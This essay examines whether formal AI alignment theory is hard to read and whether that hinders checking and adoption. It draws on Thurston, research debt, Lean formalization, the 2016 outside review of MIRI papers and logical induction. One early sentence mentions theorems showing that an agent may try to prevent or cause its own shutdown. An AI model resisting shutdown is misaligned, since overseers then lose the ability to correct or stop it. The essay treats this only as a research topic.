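# The Readability of Formal AI Alignment Theory and Its Effect on Checking and Adoption

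## What it means for a theory to be readable, and why that might matter

Formal AI alignment theory is a body of definitions, theorems and proofs intended to help make advanced AI systems safe. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, but theorists study idealised reasoners and agents and ask what must hold for any system of a given kind. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a survey in which Kirchner and colleagues sorted the alignment literature by content and found five clusters, one of which was "foundational" work on theoretical frameworks to guide the rest.

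The results are of several different kinds. Logical induction is a standard for how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove, together with an algorithm that meets the standard. Work on the shutdown problem includes impossibility theorems showing that an agent that satisfies certain reasonable-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework that extends the usual theory of rational belief to agents whose hypotheses do not include a true description of the world. Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, with proofs about what the judge can learn. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, which describes a venue founded in 2026 for such work, asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark".

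### Who writes it, and where it appears

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began much of the part of formal alignment theory called agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning and agency. The theory's authors are now a more mixed group. The journal's editors and advisers include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI associate who now directs research at a small organisation in her own field; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist; and professors at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

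Much of the early work appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and on its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka (2018) wrote that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. The developers chose a forum over a conference or a journal because they expected faster and fuller review there. Nearly three years later, according to the site's updated guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts. Longer papers went to arXiv, where authors can post preprints without peer review. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research, wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that abstract, long-term alignment work still had no good venue among academic journals.

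### Four ways to be hard to read

Legibility here means how much time and special background a competent outsider, such as a probability theorist who has never read the Alignment Forum, needs to follow a result well enough to check it or use it. Uptake means use by others, as shown by work that depends on the result, such as a theorem that needs it as a lemma. A passing citation does not count. Error-checking means finding and repairing mistakes in definitions, statements or proofs.

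How readable a text is depends on who is reading. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston recalled a workshop at which he could explain parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts it was the other way round. At least four things can make a text hard for a given reader.

A theory may be hard to read because the mathematics is hard, in which case no choice of words would make the argument short, or because the notation is unfamiliar. Thurston lists ways to think about the derivative, a first-year topic, and ends with a definition in terms of Lagrangian sections of a cotangent bundle, which most people who use derivatives every day could not follow. New vocabulary can also help readers. Thurston points out that the word "group" replaced a clumsy phrase about systems of substitutions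 and made the idea far easier to pass on. The suspected problem is idiosyncratic notation, meaning symbols, diagrams or terms that authors invent where an established field already has its own.

A reader may also follow every line without knowing why anyone wanted the theorem, or the text may not connect to what the reader already knows. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) illustrates the second problem with forcing, the technique Paul Cohen used in the 1960s to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood the proof at first. Forcing became routine material for graduate students after other mathematicians recast it in algebraic terms and tied it to familiar ideas in logic.

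The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An expository rewrite of an existing result, which alignment researchers call a distillation, can change notation, explain the motivation and add links, but it helps much less with a proof that is long and deep however it is written.

### How a high reading cost could slow a field

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares unexplained research to the shortcuts that programmers call technical debt. It gives the total effort as a + bN, where a is the effort the author puts into explaining, b is the effort each reader needs to understand, and N is the number of readers. If the author spends an hour less on explaining, a hundred readers may together lose weeks.

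The proposed mechanism is that a higher b means fewer people finish a long preprint, because researchers weigh what it might be worth against the days it will take to read. Fewer readers means fewer checks, which can sharply raise the chance that a mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose each careful reader has a one in ten chance of noticing a particular mistake, independently of the others. With fifty readers, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about half of one percent. With five readers, it is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Real readers are not independent, since people from one circle share blind spots, and a difficult text probably lowers each reader's chance of noticing the mistake too. Both effects make a small, close-knit readership even more likely to miss it.

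Poor readability should reduce extensions of a result more than checks of it, because building on a result usually takes a better grasp of it than following the proof. It should also lead to duplicated work. Someone who cannot tell from a skim that an existing theorem covers their problem will prove it again, and an author whom specialists do not read will not hear from them that the theorem is already known. Olah and Carter expect a field in this state to fragment, as people narrow their interests to what they can keep up with.

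The formula also implies, though they do not dwell on it, that an author with ten likely readers gains little by polishing a paper. A small field can therefore settle into writing for insiders even if everyone in it behaves reasonably.

Thurston recalls that as a young man he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in what he calls a conventional and formidable style that relied on background he did not explain. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. He partly blames the "high entry barrier" his papers created, but he also says that other mathematicians wanted understanding and credit of their own, and he seemed to be taking all the theorems. We can't separate the effects of these two causes from his recollection alone.

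When he next turned to three-dimensional spaces, the ideas were foreign to almost everyone, and seminars reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section of his notes. Yet the mailing list for those notes grew to about 1,200 people. He had tried to write down how he actually thought, and he also gave many talks. So readers will work hard to learn a theory when they believe the subject is worth it and the author is helping, and a theory's difficulty alone does not determine how many people will learn it.

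### Why proofs need readers

De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians in practice rely on readers to judge whether a theorem is true. They were criticising program verification, the attempt to prove software correct by long formal deductions, and they based their argument on how theorems come to be believed. They described a proof as a message that goes first to colleagues, then to referees, then to a wider audience. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it to other areas, and each of these steps is another chance to notice a mistake. Long calculations that nobody can absorb don't get this scrutiny. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of an American and a Japanese group that announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the error in the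 other's.

They also predicted that mathematicians were unlikely ever to absorb "idiosyncratic propositions" or those needing machinery that takes great effort to use. The worry about alignment theory is similar. But mathematicians can also miss errors in proofs of simple statements. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, which is about as easy to understand as any statement in mathematics, stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

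Thurston reached a similar view from inside mathematics. He wrote that reliability comes from mathematicians "thinking carefully and critically about mathematical ideas" and not mainly from formal checking. He had a stake in the matter because, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes, he was answering Jaffe and Quinn, who had used his own incompletely published work as an example of speculative mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that he had avoided their concerns, which were that authors should label honestly what they have proved and that the written record should be reliable. On verification, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal that had published their paper, and later said that their observations were excellent but their conclusions were wrong.

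The objections don't refute the descriptive point, but Thurston also gives a reason to doubt a simple version of the worry. He says communication works very well within a subfield, where people have learned each other's ways of thinking, and fails across its borders. A forum of a few hundred regulars could therefore check its own theorems competently even if outsiders couldn't understand them. Poor error-checking and poor outside adoption are separate problems, and a theory could have only one of them.

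### Other explanations for low use

Low uptake is common, so it is weak evidence that a theory is hard to read. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which were ignored. There is reason to suspect a theory's notation only if the theory is taken up less than comparable work, and even then other causes are possible.

Outsiders may understand the work and still judge it irrelevant. A machine-learning researcher could find a theorem about ideal reasoners clear and have no use for it. The ILIAD organisers acknowledge that the field moved toward experiments partly for good reasons, because researchers can now test ideas on capable models.

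The venue may be at fault. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026) says that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability, and that forums rarely provide deep expert review except to the most popular posts. An earlier announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, adds that some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers. One reader complained that the announcement seemed addressed to LessWrong. The editors answered that this was "just how we tend to talk", which suggests that venue and language are hard to separate.

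Incentives affect both whether alignment researchers write for academics and whether academics review their work. In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger describes researchers outside academia who told him that writing for conferences was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He suspected that staying unpublished also builds a "moat", since newcomers must come to the author and rivals cannot easily overtake. One commenter thought it much more plausible that the papers are not worth the effort, or that researchers exaggerate the effort because the process is "boring and frustrating". Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment and neuroscience, denied that blog posts are harder to read than papers, and believed that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same effort on journals. Academics get little credit for reviewing forum posts.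 The Alignment Journal plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, which will be a fair test of how much the lack of credit matters.

Finally, few people may have the background to read a long proof in an unfamiliar mix of logic and probability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its alignment fund, so willing researchers are not scarce when there is money. But the fund covers alignment research in general, so the number of applications is little evidence of how many researchers could read such a proof.

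### What a proof assistant certifies

If too few people are available to check proofs, software might do it. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, one such system, a small core called the kernel does this. Thurston thought formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, and De Millo and colleagues thought the length of formal proofs ruled out automatic verification. Length is largely no longer an obstacle. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project of 1,945,081 lines, which no human could sensibly read through. AI models now write much of this code and can translate ordinary mathematics into it, a task called autoformalization.

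The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited about 10,000 Lean problems from five collections and their variants. Its programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Because the variants overlap, these counts are not error rates. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 and division by zero returns 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. In one problem, the translated assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without addressing the intended question.

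*Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes that proving two formal statements equivalent supports the claim that they match the original sentence but does not establish it. De Millo and colleagues made the same point about software in 1979. They argued that because the requirement is informal and the program is formal, the step between them must be informal too.

The part of a formal proof that people must check can be small. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) gathers every definition and statement a reader must inspect, beyond Lean's standard library, into 170 lines, less than 1% of the project. Checking that part can still take people longer than the machine's work takes. OpenAI's agents needed 17 hours to formalise and check their September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that mathematicians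 were still comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim weeks later.

The 170 lines are the difficult part for alignment theory. Carleson's theorem uses concepts that analysts settled long ago, but an alignment theorist often proposes a new definition of an agent or of safe behaviour, and much of a critic's dispute would be about whether that definition captures what it is meant to. A proof assistant can check the proof in place of a reader, but the definitions, the motivation and the links to other fields still need people who can read them.

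### What different evidence could show

The most direct way to test the first step of the mechanism is to give the papers to competent outside reviewers and record how long they take and what they misunderstand. But a handful of reviewers may not resemble the wider field, and they are reading because someone asked them to.

Known errors in a theory are evidence of how closely it has been checked. Finding a mistake usually takes a close reading, and it also helps to know who found it and how long that took. If no mistakes have been reported, the result may be right, or nobody may have looked. Machine-checking a proof would settle whether the proof is correct, but not whether the definitions capture what they are meant to.

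Independent rediscovery of an idea could mean that the first version was unreadable. It could equally mean that the first version was hard to find, or that the field was ready for the idea. Thurston remarks that when a group of mathematicians advances, someone will almost inevitably prove the theorems in its path. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know whether the second group had seen the first paper and failed to recognise its own problem there.

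Expository rewrites are the closest thing to an experiment on readability, because the theorem stays the same while the wording changes. If people start to build on a result after a clear account appears, notation or motivation was probably the obstacle. If they still do not, irrelevance or hard mathematics is the more likely explanation. Other factors usually confound the comparison, since a rewrite tends to bring a new venue and more publicity. Citation counts are available for far more papers, but a low count is consistent with all of these explanations, and a high count may consist of passing mentions.

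## The 2016 outside review of papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked computer scientists from outside the alignment community to read several of MIRI's papers and answer written questions about them. It wanted to decide how much money to give MIRI, and readability was a side issue. But it did ask the reviewers whether each paper would "allow others to understand it and build on it", which is close to asking whether the paper is readable.

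### Who read what

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months. MIRI sent five:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about software that reasons about its own proofs
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy that proposed a Bayesian notion of approximation algorithms
- "Inductive Coherence", about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements
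- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", about predicting the results of very long computations
- logical induction, which nobody had yet written up and which MIRI presented in person

The selection favored papers by newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. It also tended to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers.

Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were anonymous outside reviewers. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei also reviewed the work as technical advisers. Each of the four written papers went to two advisers and two outsiders, except the HOL paper, which had only one outsider because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. That makes seven outside reviews from eight people, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference.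 The outsiders answered questions about novelty, soundness, clarity, how long someone else would need to derive the results, and what the results added to the theory of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers judged whether the work would help make AI safe.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers, including five reviews by outsiders. The reviews of Kosoy's draft, the paper MIRI most expected people to find unreadable, remain private, apart from the remark that they were very mixed.

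We know what MIRI expected because Nate Soares, its executive director, had sent the funder forecasts before the reviews began. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, later published them. For the outside reviewers he gave these probabilities:

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% |
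| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% |

He thought most readers of Kosoy's draft would "bounce off", and that most readers of the HOL paper would not understand it. He expected readers of "Inductive Coherence" to find it well written and correct but not quite see what problem it was solving. He would be "quite surprised" if anyone found "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. MIRI also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, an unenthusiastic review would be weak evidence about the quality of the work.

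### A paper in its field's own terms

Soares was most wrong about the HOL paper. HOL, short for higher-order logic, is a family of proof assistants and the logic they use. The paper's motivating case is a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Relying on the proof means trusting the proof system, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

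Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by assuming that very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. They build a copy of HOL inside HOL. If a statement can be proved in the inner copy by assuming n of these cardinals, it is true in the outer system as long as n + 1 exist. A program that starts with n can therefore approve a successor that has n − 1, which can approve another, for n generations. The paper came with software that proves these theorems automatically.

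The outside reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's paper "exceptionally well-written" and had no worries about others building on it. They thought a reader would need a good background in proof assistants but no knowledge of the particular approach the paper extends. They also guessed that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. So very few people could have written the paper, yet the reviewer found it easy to follow, which is decent evidence that a paper can contain hard mathematics and still be readable. The reviewer criticized Fallenstein and Kumar for not trying the method on any actual self-updating program and for apparently not building a proof checker that runs inside HOL.

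It is unclear how much the paper's conventional notation contributed to its warm reception, because the paper had already passed peer review at a conference on theorem proving, Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, and there was only one outside reader. The two advisers also questioned the paper's relevance despite its good presentation. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. The other doubted for similar reasons that the problem would arise in practice.

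### A gap in a proof

"Asymptotic Convergence" is about online learning, the study of algorithms that predict a sequence one item at a time and learn from the results. The authors wanted to learn from smaller computations how to predict the results of computations too large to run. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the wait for feedback keeps growing.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, use a coin example to show why this is awkward. A forecaster must predict one coin flip once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and learns each result only after making all the predictions about it. The best policy is always to say 50 percent, which gives a loss of 1/4 per prediction, measured by squared error. A gambler who always says "heads" does worse on average. But each new coin accounts for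 about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever the latest coin lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most a tenth of the number of predictions, compared with a quarter for the forecaster who says 50 percent. An algorithm that ranks forecasters by total loss will therefore repeatedly rank the gambler above the better forecaster.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on a thinned-out series of test predictions, each made after the result of the one before is known. The main theorem is that if some forecaster in the pool predicts optimally on a given subsequence, EvOp's loss there converges to that forecaster's loss. The proof needs a lemma, number 7 in the version the reviewers saw, which states that the score of an optimal forecaster stays bounded. (Lower scores are better.)

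The first outside reviewer found that the proof of the lemma did not work as written. One problem was a random quantity treated as fixed. Write rᵢ for the luck in the i-th test and vᵢ for a term that limits how far that luck can swing. A general inequality gives, for any fixed number M,

P( Σ(rᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ M ) ≤ e^(−bM),

where b is a constant. EvOp's scoring rule also charges a rival a small amount c for every test, so after t tests a rival needs an excess of Λ + ct to push the optimal forecaster's score up to Λ. The authors put this threshold in place of M, but they used the actual number of tests by a given time, which is itself random. The reviewer showed why this is not allowed. If M may be random, one can choose M to be the sum itself. The event on the left is then certain, while the bound on the right can be less than 1.

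The reviewer also suggested a remedy, which is to apply the inequality separately for every fixed t and allow for all of them. The revised paper does this by adding up the bounds:

Σₜ e^(−b(Λ + ct)) = e^(−bΛ) / (1 − e^(−bc)).

The total shrinks to zero as Λ grows, which is what the lemma needs. (The revised inequality still prints the random number of tests as the upper limit of a sum where the argument needs the fixed t, a small slip that a reader can correct.)

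The other problem concerned conditioning. The proof requires the luck in each test to average zero given what was known when the forecasters made their predictions. But the authors' definition of "what was known" referred to the total length of the test series, which can depend on later results. Learning that the series continued past test k might reveal something about the result of test k, and the luck in that test might then no longer average zero. Similarly, if you know the score of a tennis match after three sets and then hear that it went to a fifth, you can tell who won the fourth. The reviewer added that the authors had assumed without proof that their variables formed a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before.

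Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published a note confirming that the variables depended only on observations already available at the time and did form a Markov chain. The authors updated the paper, adding a footnote that calls the original definition "somewhat ill-defined" and states it properly. The theorem still held. The conditioning problem was mostly unclear writing, but the substitution was a wrong step. The reviewer had guessed that a repair would take considerable effort, but also noted that standard tools for random processes should be enough. If the paper had used those tools from the start, this part of the proof would probably have been routine to check.

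One of the three people whose reviews of this paper are public found these faults. The second outsider complained of "hand-waving" but did not identify the faults. The adviser wrote that they did not see how one theorem could be true, then guessed at a reason and read on. This is a tiny sample, but it fits the worry that mistakes in a proof can easily go uncorrected when few people read it.

### What the notation cost

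The first reviewer also objected that the authors had reintroduced an existing framework for learning with delayed feedback "with unclear notation and definitions", when the established one would have been entirely sufficient. Soares agreed that the notation "was surely more unusual than it needed to be", because MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield". But he defended the unusual setup because MIRI wanted a system that watches every possible computer program run and learns to predict the predictable ones, and he thought most of the usual simplifications would have broken the link to that problem.

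The coin example supports him. The reviewer knew the field well but missed the purpose of this central example, asking why the authors had not used a standard method that weights forecasters by their past performance. Soares replied that the example was there to show that this method fails. Existing theorems do not guarantee that it works here either. Quanrud and Khashabi prove in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that standard algorithms keep regret, the excess loss over the best forecaster in hindsight, to the order of √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. In the coin example the delays grow at least in proportion to the number of predictions n, so D grows at least like n². The bound therefore grows at least like n and cannot show that average regret goes to zero.

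The second outsider disputed the example for a different reason. They believed that the forecaster who always says 50 percent has vanishing regret in expectation, so the standard measure didn't need to be discarded. Both sides can be right, because the regret depends on whether one averages over the coin flips before or after picking the best forecaster. If one first averages each forecaster's loss over all possible flips, no forecaster beats the one who always says 50 percent, and that forecaster's regret is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues pick the best forecaster after seeing the flips and then average. Because their pool includes gamblers on both heads and tails, one of them always does well, and the regret never falls below about 15 percent of the number of predictions. A sentence comparing the two definitions would probably have prevented the dispute.

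The unfamiliar presentation caused these readers trouble but did not stop them. The adviser, who also complained of non-standard notation and terminology, wrote that it made the paper "harder than necessary to understand" but that they had managed "without too much difficulty". The complaints about substance were more damaging. The first outsider thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and produce a formally correct write-up in another month or two. The second thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. Soares called the second review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it.

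The first reviewer pointed out that the authors had missed Quanrud and Khashabi's paper and had wrongly described earlier work by Joulani and others as assuming bounded delays. The revised paper cites Quanrud and Khashabi but repeats the mistake about the work by Joulani and others.

### Clear prose with an unclear purpose

The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" are the most useful for telling notation apart from motivation. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement probability 1, so a reasoner that obeyed it would already have to know every theorem. "Inductive Coherence" instead considers an algorithm that produces a guess M(n, φ) about a statement φ and revises it as n increases. The guesses about each statement must converge, and so must the guesses M(n, φₙ) along any series of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in which each statement implies the next. The paper defines this property,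 proves some consequences and gives an algorithm that has it.

The first outside reviewer left the clarity question blank but wrote elsewhere in the review that the paper was "written clearly" and that the theorems seemed correct. They questioned the value of the work and saw no reason to care about such series of statements. They also objected that the algorithm takes double-exponential time, that someone who stops it early cannot know how close the current guess is to the final one, and that nothing guarantees the final number is a useful probability for statements the axioms neither prove nor refute. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and had much the same reaction to their motivation.

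The second outsider did answer the question about clarity, saying that the paper "could be clearer" and that the abstract in particular should state the main result precisely. They also wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness. He replied that even an algorithm with doubly exponential running time was progress, because earlier ideal theories of prediction were not computable at all.

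The adviser found the paper "significantly better written" than the average conference submission they reviewed, but said that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post about it really explained the connection to safety. They also thought it "very possible" that they had failed to understand the result and had misjudged it. A reader can evidently find a paper well written and follow its definitions, yet still feel unable to say what the theorem is for.

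Part of the reason is that neither paper contained the main point. Soares agreed that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" were not particularly compelling on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of a digit in π. MIRI was interested because the obvious methods for these two tasks seemed incompatible, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. Soares had said in advance that a strong theorist who saw the two papers together would probably be at least a little excited, but each outside review covered only one. A two-page introduction to both papers might have helped with this, though better notation in either would not have.

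### The verdict and the money

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy's reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. The output as a whole seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

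Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, but instead gave $500,000 for one year. It attributed the grant mainly to its uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, rather than to the theorems. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative but most of the criticisms as reasonable. It suggested that if reviewers could not see that the papers were important steps, either "our exposition is weak" or the importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

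A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was that a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed the finished logical induction paper very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

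The change suggests that a strong outside researcher could understand MIRI's work, despite the way it was written, if they thought the result was important. But the reviewer was already interested in AI safety, so they were less of an outsider than the professors in the 2016 review, and one enthusiast's opinion can't show what the field as a whole thinks.

### Badly explained, or not valuable?

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In 2017 he estimated that even a mature version of this research had only about a 10 percent chance of being significantly helpful. He granted that MIRI stood outside academia and wrote about its motives very differently from most academics. He thought both probably reduced interest, but not enough to explain the lack of support.

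His best argument was that the reviewers described the papers' questions and conclusions thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. If poor communication had been the main problem, he would have expected careless or dismissive reviews. Some reviewers also admired the HOL paper. He added that AI researchers had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction. He trusted the advisers' reviews most, because he had discussed the work with the advisers at length. He was only moderately confident that poor communication had not swayed the outside reviewers.

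The argument is strong for the statements of the results and weaker for the reasons behind them. One adviser wrote that they were "not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind" and offered guesses. Soares replied that one guess was not high on his list of concerns and that another missed the core of why he cared. Dewey said that he had often left conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why it thought the work necessary. Soares blamed himself for some of this. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it. He regretted not asking for such a summary earlier.

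Dewey also gave a counterexample: MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice. He was fairly sure this work was a significant advance, mostly because the few philosophers he knew to have evaluated it seriously thought so. But it had won far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected, which he attributed to social dynamics and communication. He knew of no comparable group of outsiders who had studied the work under review closely and been convinced by it.

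The same disagreement came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who was donating to MIRI, called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought the funder had graded the difficulty of the theorems and overlooked the work of finding the right definitions. Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, replied with passages in which the outside reviewers questioned those definitions, for example by asking why anyone should care about series of statements that imply one another. Cotton-Barratt accepted this. He had first read such complaints as being about clarity, but now saw that complaints about clarity and about the definitions overlapped, since MIRI might be building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or might not be building one. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its staff had more than once failed to explain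 an idea to him and then succeeded over a year later.

Another commenter doubted that a sound case could still be unclear to Dewey after 100 hours, and bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable. He lost the bet after the 2017 grant, and the money went to MIRI.

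## Logical induction: a long paper with an easily stated idea

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) came out in September 2016, too late for Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers but in time to influence the larger grant that followed. It is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians often do this informally. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, the authors were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They wanted a theory of how much their trust should increase in such cases.

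Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a provable statement that has not yet been proved, because it requires certainty about every provable statement from the start. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, and must buy and sell shares at those prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences, written Dₙ on day n.

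A trader is a program that receives the day number n, runs for a time polynomial in n, and produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. To value the trader's holdings, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with Dₙ. The authors call each labelling a world, and each one gives the holdings a value in dollars. If Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i, including the cash paid or received, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

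{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W a world that agrees with Dₙ }

has a floor but no ceiling. In other words, the trader risks a limited loss for unlimited gains. Prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit form a logical inductor.

The definition counts all the worlds still open because a trader can profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem prover outputs "φ or ψ", in every world still open at least one of the two is true, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

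The criterion relaxes a standard set by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that rational beliefs should never let a bookmaker set up a "Dutch book", a combination of bets certain to make the believer lose. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem you don't can always set one up, so only someone who knew all of mathematics could meet that standard. The new criterion covers only bookmakers with limited computing time, and it allows them to profit up to a finite limit.

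### Betting on digits of π

Suppose that each day brings a new sentence stating that a certain far-out digit of π is even, that half of these sentences are true, and that no fast program can predict which. If the market prices each one at $0.30, a trader can make money by buying a share in each, without knowing anything about any particular digit. Half the shares pay $1, so a share is worth $0.50 on average and the trader gains about $0.20 on each. After 1,000 purchases the gain is about $200, and it keeps growing.

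The trader must also limit its losses. If it bought a share every day, it would hold more and more shares in digits nobody had computed. In the world where all those digits are odd, it loses 30 cents on each share, so its possible loss would have no limit. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share. It buys, waits for the theorem prover to settle that digit, and buys again. It gets rich more slowly, but at worst it loses whatever an early run of bad luck costs, plus the price of one share. The price therefore cannot stay at $0.30 or keep returning to it. A second trader, which sells when the price is too high, rules out prices that stay above $0.50, so the price must approach $0.50.

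The same reasoning applies to theorems. If a fast program can list an endless series of them, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will take a million times longer to appear. Otherwise a trader could keep buying theorems cheaply and wait for the proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give a general limit on how long the prices take to become good. A program with such a function could decide whether any given sentence is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that.

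### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm begins by listing every polynomial-time trader. For trader number k and each whole-dollar budget b, it makes a copy of the trader and scales down the copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any world still open. It then adds all the copies together into one super-trader, giving each copy the weight 2^(−k−b). (On day n only the first n traders take part, which keeps the calculation finite.) The super-trader can lose at most

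Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

If a copy's gains are unlimited, they remain unlimited when multiplied by a fixed weight. So if any trader on the list exploits the market, the super-trader does too, and the algorithm only has to prevent exploitation by the super-trader.

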